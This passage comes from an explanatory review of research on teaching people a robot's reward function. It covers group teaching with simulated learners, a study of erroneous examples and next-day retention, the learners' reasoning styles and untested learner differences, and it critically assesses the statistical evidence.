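|---|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | Nothing | The weights and a model of a typical learner |
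| Stated weights | Nothing | The weights and a plain description of each feature |
| Full loop | Test answers | The weights, a list of possible maps and an estimate of this learner's beliefs |
| Requests | Questions | The robot's action in any situation the learner sets up |

Requests are the only method here that doesn't require knowing the robot's reward. AI Teacher can answer them for any robot whose action depends only on its current state, even if a programmer wrote the rules by hand and the behavior isn't optimal. Requests could therefore be useful for robots whose reward doesn't divide into a few features with plain names, since there would be no short list of weights to state.

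Lee and colleagues point out that their program could supply the chosen examples in a mixed method like Qian and Unhelkar's. Nobody seems to have tried this combination, which would let learners follow up their own doubts while the program tested them for mistakes they hadn't noticed.

Stating the weights could also shorten the teaching loop. A program could give the weights, set a test immediately, and demonstrate only what the learner got wrong. People who can plan from the numbers would finish quickly, and the first test map would show other learners if they had overestimated their ability to do so.

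## Which learners benefit: mixed groups, reasoning styles and memory after a day

Researchers don't yet know which people gain most from these lessons. The Carnegie Mellon group's study of mixed teams used simulated learners. The group's only study to retest people a day later had 39 participants and found no significant difference between the three kinds of lesson. Participants who explained their answers in terms of rewards tended to predict the robot's behavior better, but they may have talked about rewards because they had already worked out the robot's rewards.

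### One lesson for three people

A robot that works with a team may not have time to teach each member separately. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an emergency crew building shelters after an earthquake. A robot fetches supplies, and the crew needs to know when it will cross rubble and when it will stop to recharge. Some members are trained professionals and others are volunteers. They all watch the same demonstrations and take the same tests, so the teaching program has to select whose misunderstandings to address.

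The reward has the same three features as the delivery robot's, with rubble in place of mud. The program keeps a particle filter for each member and two more for the team, which combine the members' test answers in different ways. For a possible belief $\mathbf{x}$, the update factors are

$$\text{common: } \prod_{i}\prod_{j} p(\mathbf{x}\mid c_{ij}), \qquad \text{joint: } \max_{i} \prod_{j} p(\mathbf{x}\mid c_{ij}),$$

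where $c_{ij}$ is the constraint from member $i$'s answer to test $j$, and $p$ is the factor from the usual update rule. A belief does well in the common filter only if it fits everyone's answers. It does well in the joint filter if it fits the answers of at least one person.

Suppose two members correctly predict that the robot will make a two-action detour around the rubble, and the third sends it straight through. With a concentration of 2, as in the 2024 experiment, each belief keeps this much of its share:

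| Belief | Filter for a member who was right | Filter for the member who was wrong | Common | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's true weights | 100% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Rubble costs only one action | 60% | 100% | 36% | 100% |

The common filter moves away from the mistaken belief because two of the three answers count against it. The joint filter doesn't change, because every possible belief fits either the right answer or the wrong one and so keeps its full share.

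The common filter has a different problem, which arises when no weights fit everyone's answers. The program then leaves out the members who conflict with the rest and uses what most of the team agrees on. Here it would presumably leave out the one person who made the mistake. That person would still get more teaching, because the program stays on a knowledge component until every member has learned it, but the examples would be chosen to suit the other two.

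The joint belief covers more of the sphere than any one member's belief, so it represents less knowledge than any member has. Jayaraman and colleagues instead describe it as the knowledge that at least one member has.

### Three hundred simulated teams

In 2024, Jayaraman and colleagues compared five ways of teaching a team of three. Four taught the whole team together and differed only in which beliefs the program used to choose examples: those of the member who currently knew least, those of the member who knew most, the common belief or the joint belief. The fifth taught the members one at a time.

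All the learners were simulated. Each had its own particle filter and answered a test by drawing one set of weights from it at random and planning with them. About 70 percent of the update curve lay on the consistent side of a constraint for novices, and about 81 percent for proficient learners. All of them started with the same knowledge, so team members differed only in how quickly they learned.

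The simulated learners also got faster with practice. A novice's figure rose by 5.6 percentage points after a correction and by 3.3 after the program confirmed a right answer, then returned to its starting value for each new component. Two corrections therefore brought a novice up to a proficient learner's starting speed. The researchers gave corrections the larger effect because of a finding that people learn more from feedback on wrong answers than on right ones. They took the sizes of both increases from the same data as the starting values.

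The researchers ran 15 teams for each combination of the five methods and four kinds of team, which ranged from three novices to three proficient learners. They counted the rounds of teaching, each consisting of demonstrations, tests and feedback on one component. At the end, they measured how much of each learner's belief lay in the behavior equivalence class of the robot's policy.

Teams of three needed 7.7 rounds on average when taught together and 17.1 when taught one member at a time. The separate lessons averaged 5.7 rounds per learner, so each member of a group sat through about two more rounds than they would have needed alone. Group teaching saves the robot's time, but it saves the learners' time only if they would otherwise have to wait for one another. Three people with a screen each could take separate lessons at once and would probably finish about as soon as a group.

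Learners taught together ended with 64 percent of their belief in the right region, against 59 percent for those taught separately. The difference wasn't significant, but the researchers had expected separate lessons to produce the most knowledge. Group lessons may have helped the quicker members because they keep getting demonstrations and feedback on a component until the slowest member passes.

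Overall, whether the program used one member's beliefs or the team's made no significant difference to the number of rounds ($p = 0.74$) or to final knowledge ($p = 0.16$). But among uniform teams, those with three novices ended up knowing more when the program used one member's beliefs, and those with three proficient learners ended up knowing more when it used the team's ($p < 0.05$ for each).

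For mixed teams, no choice was significantly better. Results for teams with two novices trended in the same direction as those for all-novice teams, while results for teams with two proficient learners trended in the opposite direction. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest using team beliefs for mixed groups because lesson length then varied less across team types, but that was also only a trend. More runs could have settled the matter, since simulated learners require only computing time.

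More simulation runs wouldn't show how people would respond. A simulated learner takes in every constraint from a demonstration, with varying firmness, so an example dense with information can't overwhelm it. But in the 2021 study, people who saw only the densest examples did no better than people who saw less informative ones. Simulated learners also never talk to each other, while members of a real crew could explain the robot's behavior to a colleague who had misunderstood it.

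In 2023, the researchers were developing an online experiment with human teams. The lesson would end once the team reached a set level of knowledge, such as 80 percent. The 2024 paper still lists an experiment with people as future work, and no results seem to have appeared since. The paper recommends that the robot estimate each learner's speed during the lesson and adapt its strategy, which seems sensible, but the simulation didn't test this.

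### Learning from other people's mistakes

Narayan tested whether a different kind of test would help human participants remember what they had learned. In some mathematics lessons, students see a wrong solution, explain what is wrong with it and correct it. Narayan cites a study of children learning about decimals, many of whom think that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. Children who corrected wrong solutions did better on a later test than children who only worked through the problems.

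Narayan adapted this for the delivery and skateboard robots. Everyone got the same demonstrations, followed by tests on the same maps, with corrections for wrong answers. The format of the tests depended on the group:

- **Ordinary tests (14 people):** draw the path the robot would take.
- **Self-explanation (13 people):** draw the path and explain the reasoning behind it.
- **Wrong examples (12 people):** look at a wrong path, explain why it is wrong, then draw the right one and explain that too.

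For each test, Narayan took the wrong paths from mistakes people had made on the same map in the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues. If most of them had drawn the same wrong path, Narayan used that one. Otherwise, Narayan looked for different paths that earned the same reward and could have come from the same misconception. On one map, for example, people cut through the mud in two different places, and both routes made sense only to someone who thought that mud lowered the reward by less than two actions did.

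This is an easy way to use what earlier learners got wrong, and it doesn't require a model of the current learner. But it shows the most common mistake, which the current learner might not have made. Narayan noticed in pilot runs that people often rated a test as more helpful when it confirmed what they already believed, and suggests that the wrong examples may have confused some learners.

Anyone who saw a wrong example could also rule out the most common mistake before drawing anything. That makes the test easier to pass and may give the learner less reason to work out the trade-off.

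### The next day

Participants took a final test right after the lesson, and 30 of the 39 came back for another one 24 to 36 hours later. Both tests asked only for the robot's path. Narayan compared the three groups in six ways:

| Comparison of the three groups | $p$ |
|---|---|
| Exactly right answers, same day | 0.53 |
| Regret, same day | 0.70 |
| Exactly right answers, next day | 0.87 |
| Regret, next day | 0.93 |
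| Change in exactly right answers | 0.59 |
| Change in regret | 0.23 |

None of these differences is close to significant. The groups didn't differ significantly in how taxing they found the lesson either, although two of them had to write explanations. Narayan suspects that some people put little effort into their explanations, since a few were very short or made no sense.

Narayan nevertheless writes in the abstract that the findings suggest wrong examples and self-explanation improve retention. This claim rests on the last two rows of the table. On average, people who had taken ordinary tests got slightly fewer answers right on the second day, while the other two groups got slightly more right. With $p$-values of 0.59 and 0.23, these changes could easily be due to chance.

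Even as a trend, the result is weak evidence that wrong examples help, because regret fell most in the self-explanation group, which never saw any. Only 8 of that group's 13 people came back, while the other two groups lost two people each. If the people who returned were more careful, their scores could have held up better for that reason alone. Nobody taught them anything between the two tests, so any improvement more likely came from practice on the first test, or from chance, than from better memory.

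The study was so small that it could reliably detect only a very large effect. With 8 people in one group and 12 in another, the difference would need to be about 1.3 standard deviations for an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. That is three times the advantage the full loop had over fixed demonstrations in 2024.

Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, based on earlier studies with robots, and perhaps 40, based on classroom studies of wrong examples. If people dropped out at the same rate, that would mean recruiting about 26 to 52 per group. Even 40 may be too few, because groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and the full loop's advantage is smaller than that.

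The experiment also can't show whether testing people helps them remember the robot's behavior, because all three groups took tests during the lesson. In Roediger and Karpicke's memory research, which the teaching loop draws on, practice tests helped only when the final test came days later. If learning about a robot works the same way, the loop's advantage over fixed demonstrations should grow overnight, and the 2024 experiment would have understated it. Nobody has checked this, though it would take only a second test the next day for people who had been through the open, partial or full loop.

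### What people said they were doing

Narayan's explanations are more informative than the test scores. The two groups that had to explain themselves wrote 363 explanations, which two coders sorted into five types. On the 72 that both of them read, they agreed 78 percent of the time. Narayan then classified each of the 25 people by the type they had used most often:

| Most common type of explanation | People |
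|---|---|
| Weighing rewards and costs, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | 15 |
| Restating the task, such as reaching the destination | 4 |
| Saying how confused or confident they were | 3 |
| Copying earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One person in the first row wrote that fetching the green object (the disguised charger) would add too much distance to be worth it. A person who was copying wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

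Lee, Admoni and Simmons had done something similar in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their participants could leave comments if they wished, and two coders sorted 47 of these, agreeing on 79 percent. One coder classified 25 of the comments as IRL and 7 as copying, and the other classified 27 and 9. The remaining comments were unclear. The proportions differed between the two experiments in that paper:

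| Type of comment | First experiment (2 or 3 demonstrations per task) | Second experiment (5 demonstrations per task) |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | 32% | 68% |
| Copying | 27% | 12% |
| Unclear | 41% | 20% |

The researchers suggest that people copy when a task is unfamiliar and start to think about rewards once they have seen more of it, which would fit earlier findings by Lage and colleagues. But the evidence is thin, because the comments listed in Lee's thesis came from 27 of the 162 participants, and only 9 of those 27 were in the first experiment. People who choose to write about their reasoning may also reason differently from those who don't.

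One of the 27 participants reasoned almost exactly as the IRL model describes. They wrote an inequality for each of the five delivery demonstrations, assumed that each action reduced the reward by 1, and worked out that entering a yellow square reduced it by at least 3 and finishing the delivery added at least 20. Both bounds were correct, since the robot's actual values were 3 and 26. The same participant had struggled with an earlier task.

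Narayan's data are better evidence that people think this way, because everyone in two of the groups had to explain every answer. But the setting may have encouraged this thinking in both studies. The 2021 tutorials had already named the reward's features, so people were likely to start by asking what each one was worth. A bystander who sees a robot on the street might instead remember what it did last time.

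A person's style can also change during a session. In 2021, 15 people left more than one comment. The coders agreed that 8 kept to one style and 4 switched, but disagreed about the other 3. (Lee's thesis gives the total as 11, but the breakdown adds up to 15.) One person wrote about memorizing patterns in one comment and wondered how the yellow squares affected the score in another. Classifying people by their most common type of explanation, as Narayan did, hides changes like this.

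### Does thinking about rewards help?

In Narayan's study, the 15 people who mostly weighed rewards and costs generally gave more right answers and had lower regret than the others, both on the day of the lesson and on the next. The exception was the one person in the "other" category, who did about as well and sometimes better. Narayan considers the overall result promising for teaching methods that assume IRL, and suggests that roboticists should encourage people to weigh rewards and costs.

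The comparison is between 15 people and groups of four, three, two and one, and Narayan doesn't report a significance test for it. The main problem is that people chose their own style of explanation, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Someone who hasn't worked out that a detour is worth taking may have nothing to write except that the robot should reach its destination, while someone who has can explain the detour. In that case, the style of explanation is a result of success rather than its cause. This is especially likely in the category for confusion and confidence, since people who say they are lost will probably predict badly however they reason.

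Differences in effort or arithmetic skill could also produce this pattern. A person in a hurry may restate the instructions and then draw a careless path. People who are good at arithmetic may naturally talk about costs and compare two routes more easily.

An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning each participant a reasoning style. Before each prediction, half the participants would have to say what each object must be worth to the robot, and the other half would say which earlier map the new one most resembled. If the first half predicted better, the reasoning itself would probably be helping. Narayan's study weakly suggests that the effect isn't large. If writing explanations led people to think about rewards, and this helped them, the two groups that wrote explanations should have beaten the group that didn't. They weren't detectably better, though the groups were very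 small.

A teaching program's assumption that learners use IRL is therefore reasonable for most people but wrong for some. For example, a learner might see the robot take a two-action detour around one patch of mud, then drive through the mud on a map with two patches. A learner who copies might conclude that the robot avoids one patch and ignores two. On a new map with one patch and a four-action detour, they would send the robot around the mud.

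This learner has no particular view about the penalty for mud, but the particle filter would treat this answer as evidence that the learner thinks it is larger than the penalty for four actions. The remedial demonstration would show the robot driving through mud again, and the learner might just add it to the list of patterns to remember.

The program could use the same map to detect the problem. Someone who had inferred from the two demonstrations that the penalty for mud is between two and four times the penalty for an action would send the robot straight through, so their answer would differ from a copier's. The program already chooses tests that look different from the demonstrations, but it doesn't look for maps on which copying and inference lead to different answers. If it found that a person was copying, it could show them more examples of situations they were likely to meet, or explain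 that the robot is weighing one penalty against another.

### Differences nobody has tested

Prior knowledge is probably the most important gap, because the program gives every learner the same starting beliefs. Disguising mud and chargers as colored shapes makes the experiment cleaner, but people who meet a real robot can recognize mud. Some of their assumptions will help them learn faster, and others will mislead them in ways that the shapes prevented.

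Narayan reports that wrong examples in mathematics classes tend to help students who already know more about the subject. If the same is true here, it might make sense to show wrong examples to people who are used to robots and only correct ones to beginners. Narayan left this to future work.

The studies don't compare people by their experience with robots either. The "proficient" learners in the simulated teams only learned faster and had no special knowledge of robots. Lee and Narayan recruited their participants from a general website for volunteers, although one intended user of the research is an engineer who has to certify a robot. An engineer may already think in terms of rewards, and might do better with a list of weights than most of Lee's participants did.

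Participants' ages varied a good deal, but the published results don't report scores by age. The average age was 26 in the 2021 study, 32 in the 2024 experiment and 41 in Narayan's, where the oldest participant was 77. These age differences are another reason not to compare scores across the studies. Apart from Narayan's work on reasoning styles, no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined any of these learner differences in people learning a robot's reward.

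It may also be wrong to think of people as good or bad learners in general. In 2021, Lee, Admoni and Simmons measured how consistent each person's performance was across the three tasks. A value of 1 would have meant that people differed from one another by the same amount on every task, and the result was 0.37. That figure describes the average of all three tasks. If $r$ is the typical correlation between a person's scores on any two of them, then

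$$\frac{3r}{1+2r} = 0.37,$$

which gives an $r$ of only about 0.16. Part of the reason is that each task had just six questions, marked right or wrong, so luck played a large role. But a score on one task was a poor guide to a score on another. A crew that is mixed when it learns about one robot might be fairly uniform when it learns about the next, and a program would have to estimate people's speed afresh each time.

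The studies provide almost no evidence about people who make no mistakes during the lesson. In the 2024 study, only one learner taught with the full loop made none, and the researchers excluded that person.

Neither Lee's experiments nor Narayan's tested people before the lesson, so their scores measure how well people could predict the robot afterward, not how much they had improved. A few test maps before the first demonstration would provide a baseline and let a program skip whatever the learner could already predict.
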